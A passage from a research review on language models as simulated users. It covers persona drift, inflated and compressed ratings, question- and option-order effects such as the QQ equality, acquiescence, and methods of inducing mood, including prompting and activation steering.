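Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at working out what kind of person fits a conversation. As support, they note that the same two models were also the worst at repeating their persona's details after a book conversation. But Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the survey, which doesn't fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B also often refused to answer personal questions, and a model that refuses in both conditions can look stable however much its simulated user has changed.

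Chance alone produces some distance, even without drift. With 30 trials per condition, the average distance is about 0.10 for a yes-or-no question whose answers split evenly. Gemini 3 Flash had only 5 trials for each of 10 personas, which raises the average to about 0.25, so its results deserve less weight.

Choosing control questions is a bigger difficulty for research on context effects. In the survey setting, some controls asked how much of a priority terrorism or gun violence should be. A real person who has just read a statement about border security might rate terrorism as more urgent because of ordinary priming, so a change in that answer does not necessarily mean the model is simulating a different person. Race, citizenship and whether the user had heard of a book are safer controls, since one statement or a short chat should not change them. But they can miss drift, because a model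 could turn a contented user into a miserable one without changing the user's race. Lin and colleagues found that answers to demographic controls hardly changed for some models in the book conversations. A study of mood would need controls that depend on temperament but not on current mood, such as how satisfied the user was last year. Even these are imperfect, because mood can affect what people remember.

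### Filling in the persona

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose specifying more of the simulated user's characteristics before the condition appears. After each condition, they ask the simulated user another question, such as how often the person reads reviews, and pool the answers from both conditions. They add one randomly chosen answer to the persona and start again, using the same enlarged persona in both conditions. They add two characteristics at a time and stop when the distance is small enough.

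In the survey, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the drift in several models. The drift fell once the personas included religion, and fell further with questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the book and film conversations, the procedure clearly helped in some combinations of model and setting, including Gemma-4-31B in both settings, but it hardly helped GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the measured improvement may not be real, because a detailed persona makes the answers more predictable, which also reduces the part of the distance that comes from chance.

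The measured effect of the condition also changed as the personas grew, then levelled off. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, although a stable estimate can still be biased.

Lin and colleagues included the user's mood that day among the questions they used to fill in the book and film personas. This makes sense when comparing recommenders, because it keeps mood equal in the two conditions. An experiment on mood has to let mood vary and hold constant what usually goes with it, such as habitual happiness, health and recent events. In the invented example, writing "usually unhappy" into 30% of the personas and "usually content" into the rest would bring the measured effect back to −0.2, provided the model kept to these descriptions after reading about the bad mood.

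### The price experiments

Gui and Toubia found the same problem earlier, in a study of shopping. They described 40 grocery products to GPT-4o-mini at prices from zero to twice the usual level and asked it to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. None of these should change when an experimenter sets a price at random.

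They then asked the model whether it would buy each product and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when free products were excluded. The invented details could plausibly explain why the model bought less at very low prices, since a very cheap product might be about to expire.

Adding demographic details to the prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Stating a rival drink's price in the prompt created another problem, because simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price. Gui and Toubia also tested describing customers with between 14 and 30 characteristics, starting with demographics and adding traits such as risk aversion and financial literacy. As they added characteristics,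 the predictions became more accurate at first and then less accurate. Gui and Toubia attribute the decline to focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever the question mentions.

Focalism is a particular problem for research on mood. People usually aren't thinking about their mood when they rate something, but describing the user as sad in the prompt makes sadness one of the few facts the model has. The model may treat it as a reason for a low rating, even if the simulated population has not changed. A negative control cannot detect this error, which remains even when the persona is filled in.

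Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment. They argue that a question about buying at a given price is ambiguous, because the price could be one an experimenter set or one a shopper happened to find. In their revised prompt, they told the model that the price was random, what its range was, and that the customer did not know this. Predictions improved for every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Some of the gain may come from another change to the prompt, which also told the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert instead of acting as the customer.

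A prompt for a mood experiment could likewise say that the experimenters had assigned the mood at random. It would also have to say that the user doesn't know this, so that the simulated user doesn't discount the mood when giving a rating. The method is harder to apply in a training loop, where the context comes from the policy's own replies and isn't randomly assigned.

### Ratings that are too high

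Even without any manipulation, simulated users tend to rate assistants more favourably than people do. Zhou and colleagues measured this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. Their 451 participants role-played customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, then filled in a survey. The researchers compared the participants' behaviour and ratings with those of 31 simulators. They detail the rating gaps for GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model whose agreement with people was close to average.

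| Survey question | Answer options | GPT-5.1's rating minus people's | As a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | about −4% |

The inflation was largest for human-likeness, which depends heavily on impressions, and absent for task success, where GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people. This matters for context effects because mood should most influence ratings based on impressions, and the simulator was least accurate on those ratings.

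GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that people had taken part in, so easier conversations cannot explain the gap between its ratings and theirs. In a full simulation, easier conversations would probably widen the gap. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information early and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The human ratings may also be too high, because the participants were pretending to have a problem. Someone who had really lost a booking might have been angrier and given lower ratings, which would make the true gap larger.

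The other simulators were also inaccurate. Among the 16 in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, the average rating error ranged from 22% to 38% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably closer to people, except within the GPT series. The three models with the largest rating errors were among four that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people, although a simulator that learned to write messages may simply be bad at answering surveys.

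*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which studies other conversations, likewise finds that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones and give chatbots much more positive feedback. UserLM, a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, generally came closer to real behaviour in that study, but it did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' role-playing tasks.

A high baseline rating can distort context effects even when the model responds to mood realistically. If simulated users give an average baseline rating of 4.7 on a five-point scale, a good mood can raise it by at most 0.3, while a bad mood can lower it by much more. The simulator would then seem more sensitive to bad moods than to good ones because the scale ends at 5.

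Some common measures of agreement cannot detect this kind of inflation. Naous and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare simulated ratings with reference ratings at 9,484 points in WildChat conversations. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so a simulator that added a point to every rating, or halved the distances between them, could still get a perfect score.

### Ratings that vary too little

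The best recent evidence on spread concerns life satisfaction, not ratings of assistants. In September 2026, Powdthavee compared the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories with predictions from six models. He calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction within each of ten income groups and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight.

| Source | Average standard deviation | Reduction from the human figure |
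|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by a larger percentage, roughly 43% for Gemini and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Part of this loss of variation arises because the model was told to give the answer the person would most likely give, and best guesses vary less than people's actual answers. Two standard statistical models that predicted life satisfaction from the same survey also produced too little variation. The differences between language models are harder to interpret, because Powdthavee used the default sampling settings, which may differ between companies, and collected only one answer per person. Several answers per person would have made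 it possible to separate differences between simulated people from random variation in sampling.

The models nevertheless reproduced much of the pattern in the human data. Life satisfaction rose by 0.22 points per income group among people and by 0.24 to 0.28 in the models. Poorer people's ratings varied more than richer people's, and all six models reproduced this. The spread of ratings was 25% greater for unemployed people than for employed people in the human data, and 12% to 38% greater in the models. The match was far from exact, and it was weaker for individual countries than for the whole sample.

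One of Powdthavee's follow-up tests resembles a context experiment. He took 2,000 of the profiles and gave each one all ten income levels in turn, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5's predicted life satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per level. It had risen by 0.26 across the full set of real profiles, because richer respondents also differed in education, work and much else. The samples differ, but the contrast shows how a detailed persona can separate the effect of one fact from the effects of others that usually accompany it. If the persona left those other facts out, the model could fill them in itself.

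Models are often least accurate for people at the extremes. In their earlier study of 64,000 people and four older models, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the largest errors for people who rated their lives 4 or lower. Errors also rose, but less, for those close to 10. The models exaggerated how much poor health and unemployment lower life satisfaction, and understated the importance of feeling free to make one's own choices. If the same holds for ratings of assistants, simulators will produce too few very dissatisfied users and may lower ratings too much when the prompt mentions a misfortune.

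Simulated users also vary less than real people in their conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that they differ less from one another in what they talk about, and that their own conversations vary less from one subject area to the next. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar work on customers, in which the differences between groups were smaller among simulated customers than among real ones.

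### How spread changes the standardised effect

Differences in spread as large as these can badly distort comparisons of *d*. Suppose a bad mood lowers ratings by 0.2 points in both people and simulated users. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the simulated ones 0.8, then

people: *d* = 0.2 / 2 = 0.10,

simulated users: *d* = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

If mood shifts simulated and human ratings by the same number of points, a simulator with a smaller standard deviation appears more sensitive to mood when the effect is measured in standard deviations. It would appear two and a half times as sensitive if its standard deviation were 40% of the human figure, which is realistic because GPT-5.6 Luna's was 40% in Powdthavee's study.

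A simulator can also match the human *d* of 0.10 while its ratings move too little. With a standard deviation of 0.8, they would move by only 0.08 points, less than half the human shift. In the extreme case, called saturation, the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, so the standard deviation is close to zero and *d* can be enormous or impossible to calculate.

The number of ratings a developer draws from each simulated user also affects *d*. Suppose that ratings vary between simulated users with a standard deviation of 0.7, and between repeated draws for the same user with a standard deviation of 0.6. With one draw per user, the overall standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92, and a shift of 0.2 gives a *d* of 0.22. Averaging many draws for each user removes the variation between draws and raises *d* to 0.29. A person normally gives one rating per conversation, so a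 single draw per simulated user is the closer equivalent.

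## Question order and answer format

Researchers who simulate surveys use "order effect" for three kinds of effect. A question-order effect occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. An option-order effect occurs when reversing the answer scale, so that it starts at "very satisfied" instead of "very dissatisfied", changes the answer. An item-order effect occurs when a question compares two things, such as two assistants, and the answer depends on which is named first. Only question-order effects match the human effects on wellbeing ratings. A model can show one of these effects without showing another, so an experiment on answer options is weak evidence of how a simulated user would react to an earlier question.

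### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents rated Clinton first, and the rest rated Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, starts from this poll to test language models. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

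| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 60% | 68% |
| The two answers disagree | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Both are honest | 44% | 51% |
| Neither is honest | 34% | 26% |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points on trust when the question about each man came first, but by only 3 when it came second. Fewer respondents trusted each man when the Clinton question came first. The share who trusted only one of them hardly changed, so starting with Clinton in effect moved about 7 in every 100 respondents from trusting both men to trusting neither.

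According to Kang, the same regularity holds closely across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. It goes by the name of the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because it follows from a model of judgement that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. For two yes-or-no questions A and B,

*q* = P(answers disagree, A first) − P(answers disagree, B first) = 0.

The equality can hold even when order effects are large. Clinton's rating moved by 7 points, while *q* was only −0.004. The equality is a useful test for simulated users because a model could reproduce each politician's average rating and still fail it.

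Passing the test would not show that a model answers as people do. Kang proves that a very simple process also satisfies the equality. Suppose a fraction *r* of respondents repeat their first answer whatever the second question is, and the rest answer the second question as if it stood alone. If shares *a* and *b* say yes to the two questions when each comes first, the answers disagree with probability

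(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*],

which is the same in either order. A model with a habit of repeating itself could therefore pass.

### A test on a small open model

Kang ran the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with about four billion parameters. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from past surveys and five were new. The other three were copies of survey pairs with the names changed, to check whether the model had memorised the published results.

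The procedure starts by asking the model the first question and reading off the probability of each answer. The conversation then continues in two branches, one as if the model had answered yes and the other as if it had answered no, with the second question asked in both. The branches are necessary because multiplying the probabilities from two separate conversations would assume that the first answer doesn't influence the second. If the model gives yes a probability of 60% on the first question and 90% on the second question in the yes branch, the probability of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

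For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer more than 99% of the probability at over half of the points where it answered. Kang calls such pairs saturated. For eight pairs, Kang could also tell the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, and seven of them were still saturated.

The letters attached to the answers also affected the results. For 13 pairs, the model chose between options labelled A and B, and Kang tried the letters both ways round. In eight of these pairs, swapping the letters changed *q*, or the total size of the order effects, by more than 0.3. For one pair, *q* was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. Four pairs satisfied the equality under one labelling and violated it under the other, so a researcher who used only one labelling could have mistaken an effect of the letters for the model's opinions.

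### Why near-certain answers give no verdict

After averaging over the two labellings, Kang found that 5 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. This split does not show on which pairs the model was human-like. If a model says yes to both questions with near certainty in both orders, its answers almost never disagree, so *q* is close to 0 and the model passes even though order had no effect. If the second answer then flips to no in one order, the answers almost always disagree in that order and almost never in the other, so *q* jumps to nearly 1 or −1. Kang's respondent instruction moved one pair from −0.01 to −1.00 in this way. Among people, by contrast, about 22% give answers that disagree, whichever order the questions come in.

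Saturation can also hide an order effect on a model's probabilities as large as the one seen in people. Changing the question order raised Clinton's rating from 50% to 57%, a rise of about 0.28 in log odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. If a model starts at 99.75%, the same rise takes it to only 99.81%, a difference too small to detect in a thousand sampled answers.

Kang tested one small model and does not claim that the results apply to others. Training a model to follow instructions may concentrate its responses on one answer, but the experiment could not separate this effect from that of the letters or the questions. Kang's prompts also did not describe a particular person. Powdthavee's simulated respondents had much more detailed personas and were far from saturated, so adding detail may help.

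### Marriage and life satisfaction

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2 on text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model that newer models have surpassed. One was the marriage experiment, in which they asked the model how satisfied it was with its relationship and with its life as a whole, 520 times in each order.

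| Sample | Correlation, life question first | Correlation, relationship question first |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1991 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.45 | −0.49 |

Question order did not significantly change GPT-3.5's correlation between relationship happiness and life happiness, a result closer to Many Labs 2 than to the 1991 study. But the correlation was negative in both orders, so runs with higher ratings for the relationship tended to have lower ratings for life. A simulator that matched the human order effect but reversed the correlation would be of little use to a developer.

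The test had little chance of producing a human-like result. Each run started from the same prompt with no persona, so the ratings varied only through random sampling, whereas the correlation in people exists because some have better marriages than others. The prompt also contained both questions, so the model had already processed the relationship question even when the life question came first. The original experiment depends on people not having thought about the relationship question before they answer the life question.

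Personas would solve the first problem but create another. If the persona mentions an unhappy marriage, that fact is in the prompt whichever question comes first, so question order may no longer matter. If the persona leaves the marriage out, the model has to invent one, and its first answer becomes evidence for its second.

Based on Many Labs 2, a human-like simulator would show a correlation of about 0.4 in both question orders, with a difference (Cohen's *q*) within about 0.1 of zero. A rise like the one in 1991 would be a warning sign that the model may have learned that famous result from textbooks. Detecting such small differences takes many simulated people. With 520 per order, the 95% margin of error on *q* is about ±0.12, and reducing it to ±0.05 would take roughly 3,000 per order.

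No known study has repeated the dating-and-happiness version on a language model. Gallup's experiment with political questions might be a better test than either version, because it had a large effect on people's average rating. A human-like simulator should give ratings about half a rung lower on the ladder after the political questions.

### Direct comparisons of question order

Two studies from 2026 varied the order of questions for both people and models. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues used a survey in which 843 Americans rated their support, from 1 to 4, for affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from home. Some rated the nearby project first, and others rated the distant one first. Eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the same questions while playing renters or homeowners of different political parties.

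Support fell when the project was close, and in the human sample it fell by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. Only Qwen 2.5 14B came close to this gap, with 0.242, but that figure is an average over two question orders, each of which matched the human result poorly. Question order changed the model's gap by 0.367 points, which implies a gap of about 0.06 when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. In people, order changed the gap by only 0.036, which is not distinguishable from zero.

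Order also significantly changed this gap in three of the other models. In two models it changed the overall drop in support by nearly 0.9 points, about twice the entire drop among people. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether any model was more sensitive to order than people. The human estimate is imprecise, but Qwen's shift is well above the upper end of the human 95% interval, 0.235.

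The models that seemed stable may just have been saturated, meaning their answers varied too little to show a change. Phi-4 showed no significant change in the gap, but its answers did not vary at all in at least half of the groups that Cai and colleagues compared.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from a 2019 study. In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. After learning that one of them had performed surgery, participants estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. Either before or after the other questions, they also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery.

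Question order affected both people and the models, but it affected the models more. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. This is the chance that a random answer from one order is higher than a random answer from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. It ignores the size of the difference, so it can be large when the shift is small. Claude always answered 100% when the questions about doctors and nurses in general came first, and typically 95% when they came last. Its answers therefore shifted by about five percentage points, and the correlation was large because the answers in one order did not vary.

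This shift plausibly occurs because the models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. With that answer already in the conversation, anyone who had performed surgery had to be the doctor. People tended to allow that a few nurses might operate, so for them the person could still be a nurse. The order effect in the models may therefore come from making later answers consistent with extreme earlier ones. A simulated user who has just called an assistant useless might be affected in a similar way. Earlier numerical ratings can also act as anchors for later ones.

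In a second task, about pilots and flight attendants, question order again shifted both models' estimates but had no effect on those of 348 people. People's sensitivity to order seems to depend on the topic, and the two models seem to have been more sensitive than people in both tasks. Both models are older, and the answers were probabilities, so the effects may differ in size for satisfaction ratings from current simulators.

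### The order of the answer options

Tjuatja and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made the first broad comparison of language models with known human habits in surveys. They tested nine models, including several versions of Llama 2, for five human tendencies: agreeing with statements, reacting differently to "forbid" and "not allow", favouring options in certain positions, saying "don't know" more often when the survey offers it, and picking a middle option when there is one.

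As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues also made harmless changes to the questions, such as adding typing errors, which do not normally alter people's answers. If a typing error shifts a model's answers as much as reversing the options does, the shift from reversing the options is not evidence of a human habit. All nine models changed their answers significantly after harmless changes, and none matched people on all five habits. Llama 2 70B came closest, but harmless changes also shifted its answers in the tests of three habits. Chat-trained models were generally less human-like, which matters because role-playing simulators are chat models.

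Early models could react to reversed options in ways that people would not. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation, it chose "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of runs. With the options reversed, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3%. When asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect, it answered "a lot" in over 99% of runs, but "no praise" in 96% when the scale was reversed. Reversal made much less difference to some other near-unanimous answers, including how much blame the chairman deserved for a harmful side effect.

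Later models still tend to favour the last answer option, which is known as recency bias. Kang reports that Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) found it in almost all of the 18 models they tested. They ran 334,800 simulated interviews using questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and altered the questions in ten ways. This recency bias differs from the recency found in ratings of chatbots, where people seem to give more weight to the last part of a conversation.

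*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine models with people on a question about attention to politics from the American National Election Studies. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered the share of people choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points. The effect in the models varied in both size and direction, so a developer cannot assume that a simulator's answers will shift in the same direction as people's.

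The same benchmark suggests that harmless rewording is no longer the main problem. When researchers rephrased questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. The models' consistency could be a real improvement since 2023, but saturation would also produce it, because a small change of wording rarely changes a near-certain answer.

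Option order can also distort comparisons between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes a small check on three models that simulated older and younger Europeans. Reversing the options changed the difference between the age groups from 1.00 to 1.33 in a Mistral model, from −0.17 to −0.50 in a DeepSeek model, and from 0.50 to −1.67 in a model called Terra. For Terra, the reversal changed which age group appeared lonelier. These estimates are rough, and the paper presents them only as a diagnostic, but developers might ask simulated users similar questions about wellbeing.

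### Agreeing with statements

Developers often measure satisfaction by asking users whether they agree with statements such as "The assistant understood what I needed". People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this shifts answers by around 10%. If simulated users shared this habit, they would appear more satisfied than they were.

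Tjuatja and colleagues tested acquiescence on only 176 questions, some of which used phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" that can affect people's answers independently of acquiescence. The 2025 study covered more than 37,975 variations of questions and found that models, unlike people, who tend to say yes, leaned towards answering no, whether no meant agreement or disagreement. The inflated ratings that Zhou and colleagues found in simulated customers therefore probably don't come from a general tendency to say yes.

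Satisfaction surveys that contain only positive statements cannot separate satisfied users from those who agree regardless of what a statement says. Using equal numbers of positive and negative statements is safer. A user who agrees both that the assistant understood them and that it missed the point is probably agreeing by habit, while one who agrees only with the first is satisfied. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses a balanced index of this kind in an audit of 61 models as survey respondents.

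### The order of the things compared

When people compare two things, their answer can depend on which one the question names first. In an experiment by Tversky and Gati, people rated a less prominent country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. For example, North Korea seems more like China than China seems like North Korea. One explanation is that people start from the features of the country they read first, and China has many features that North Korea lacks.

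Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 21 pairs of countries, testing all 96 combinations of eight models, three wordings and four temperatures. They counted a combination as human-like only if it showed a significant effect in the human direction and gave both orders about the same score when they appeared in one prompt, as most people presumably would.

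Nine combinations met both conditions. Uprety and colleagues regard two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4, as matching people, because these models also gave identical scores when they saw both orders together. GPT-4 did so at only one temperature and with one wording. This evidence is weak because, at a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 independent tests, and the researchers did not correct for this. An effect that disappears when the temperature changes is also a poor basis for a simulator, since developers usually choose the temperature for other reasons.

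Vitali and Banaji found an item-order effect in ratings of a person, which are closer to ratings of an assistant. The models they tested rated someone who had said that a man doing a certain job was more likely than a woman to belong to the profession. The models' ratings shifted depending on whether the man or the woman came first in the description, but people's ratings did not.

### One question or several at a time

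Putting each question in a separate prompt avoids question-order effects, but it is expensive. *SCBO* (2026), which proposes a way of grouping survey questions for language models, notes that when a model answers several questions together, each answer depends on the other questions in the group and their order. The paper describes this as partly an advantage, since a correct earlier answer can help the model with the next question. For research on context effects, this dependence is a problem because grouping can create order effects that the experimenter didn't intend.

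Simulated users that answer each question separately may also be less consistent than people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 47 models that write out their answers with 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a scale. The writing models could base each of 68 answers on the previous ones, while the decision models gave a separate set of probabilities for each question. Of the 47 writing models, 33 reproduced the correlations between people's answers better than any decision model did. The decision models' averaged probabilities came much closer to the spread of human answers than their single rounded ratings did. The two types also differed in their prompts and other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier answers.

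Earlier questions can affect a model's answers even when it gives no reasons for them. When Cai and colleagues placed the original survey's opening questions and a set of true-or-false questions about housing before the main ones, the difference between Qwen's support for nearby projects and its support for distant ones changed by 0.289 points.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. Cai and colleagues had three models either choose an answer directly or write a short explanation first. The two methods gave different answers in 21% of comparisons for Qwen 2.5 14B, 30% for Phi-4 and 35% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of these differences come from random variation or the longer instructions. When the explanation came after the choice, and so could not have affected it, Phi-4's answers still differed from the direct ones in 21% of comparisons, but Qwen's differed in only 4% and Gemma's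 in 1%. Writing the reasons first therefore probably caused most of the change for Qwen and Gemma. With the explanation first, Gemma's average support fell by 0.36 points on the four-point scale. Naous and colleagues' simulator also writes a thought before each rating, so its ratings may differ from those it would give if asked only for a number.

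## Mood

Mood is harder to manipulate in a simulated user than question order. A researcher can test question order by swapping two questions and comparing the answers, but there is no agreed way to put a language model in a mood. Researchers have used at least four methods and often describe them all as inducing emotion. They write the emotion into the item that the model judges, assign it to the persona, try to produce it with earlier text, or impose it by altering the model's internal calculations. These methods test different things, and some have little to do with a real user's incidental mood.

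### Four ways to add an emotion

Suppose a developer wants to know whether sadness lowers a user's rating of some tax advice.

| Where the emotion goes | Example | Who has the emotion | Is it stated in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | The assistant sounds sad while explaining the tax rules | The assistant | Usually |
| The persona | "You are feeling sad today" | The simulated user | Yes |
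| Earlier text | The user mentions that their dog has died, then asks about tax | The simulated user | Not necessarily |
| The model's activations | Software shifts numbers inside the model towards a pattern typical of sad text | The simulated user | No |

A real user's incidental mood is the mood they happen to be in when they give a rating, and they usually aren't thinking about it when the rating question appears. Emotion in the item, such as the assistant's tone, is different because it is part of what the user is rating.

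Describing a mood in the persona assigns it to the right person, the simulated user. But because the prompt states the mood outright, the model may give it too much weight, an effect called focalism that Gui and Toubia found with prices.

In an ordinary simulation, the closest match to a person's mood is text from earlier in the conversation. For example, the user mentions a dog and then moves on to tax, and the prompt contains no description of the user's feelings or link between the two subjects. The match is imperfect because a person may forget about the dog after twenty minutes of tax questions, while the remark stays in the model's prompt until the end. The remark can also cause user drift if the model infers from it that the user is, say, older and lonelier.

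Changing a model's activations resembles inducing a mood with no obvious cause, like waking up irritable. Context can otherwise reach a simulated user only through the prompt. But changing activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to users of their commercial models.

### Emotions in the item

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to short accounts of questionable behaviour. They mainly used 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose situations without broad moral agreement.

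For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and added each to a separate version of the text without explaining it. For example, somebody bought a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average change in rating from the original version. The last two columns leave out relief and remorse, which often had the opposite effect to the other emotions in their group.

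| Model | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
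| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |

The stronger models' ratings shifted less, and the averages for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash never moved by more than a quarter of a point. The averages were stable partly because the effects of different emotions cancelled out. Remorse tended to make behaviour more acceptable, presumably because it suggests the person knows they did wrong, while relief often made it less acceptable. Without these two emotions, GPT-5.1's average shifts were about twice as large.

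Saim and Jiang also tested 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, arranged in groups of four. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner for a good reason, such as an anniversary, or a bad one, such as having cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% for GPT-5.1. Saim and Jiang compared the emotional versions only with the originals, not with versions containing a neutral phrase such as "feeling awake", so some of these reversals might have happened with any change in wording.

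The rating prompt probably also made the effects larger, because it included all three versions together and an instruction to consider how much the emotion changed the acceptability. This makes the model more likely to find a difference, whereas a user rating an assistant sees only one version of the conversation.

#### The human comparison

For comparison, four people each rated all three versions of 100 situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 for versions with a positive emotion and 4.07 for versions with a negative one. Only one of the four rated behaviour as more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts found in the models.

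The study is reasonable evidence that small models overreact, but with only four people it cannot show whether the stronger models differ from humans. For negative emotions, the four people's individual average shifts ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average human shift is roughly −0.5 to +1.0. This interval excludes Qwen-3-8B's shift of −1.15 but easily includes GPT-5.1's −0.24. The interval for positive emotions, about −0.2 to +0.6, includes the shifts of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

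All four people rated behaviour as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, as most of the models did. The four people disagreed about the effect of anger, with average shifts between −1.1 and +0.6.

#### The narrator's emotion and the rater's mood

Saim and Jiang present their experiment as a test of the theory that people use their own feelings as information when making judgements. But the feelings in the experiment belong to the narrator, whose state of mind can be a legitimate reason for a moral judgement. For example, cutting off a teenager's internet access out of anger is arguably worse than doing it out of compassion. A person who takes the narrator's feelings into account is not mistaking their own mood for an opinion about the behaviour, so the results are not evidence that a simulated user's own mood changes its ratings.

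The design resembles the job of a separate judge in a training system, which reads transcripts where the user may sound angry or grateful. The user's emotion is therefore part of the item being rated. If judges react as the smaller models did, a naturally cheerful user will raise the assistant's score. Some of that reaction is appropriate, because a user's gratitude is often good evidence that the assistant helped.

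### Emotions in the persona and the activations

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave the emotion to the model making the judgement. Norbert Schwarz, who ran the 1983 mood experiments with Clore, is a co-author. They compared two ways of doing this, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a human experiencing an emotion such as fear, and described what that feels like. They adjusted the emotion's strength with words such as "mildly" or "highly".

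The other method, activation steering, leaves the prompt alone. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Using a collection of emotional and neutral texts, the researchers found the direction in which these numbers tend to differ between, for example, fearful and neutral writing. They then pushed the numbers in that direction while the model produced its answer:

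*h*′ = *h* + *β* × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the list of numbers at one layer, *v* is the fear direction, ‖*v*‖ is its length and *β* sets the strength.

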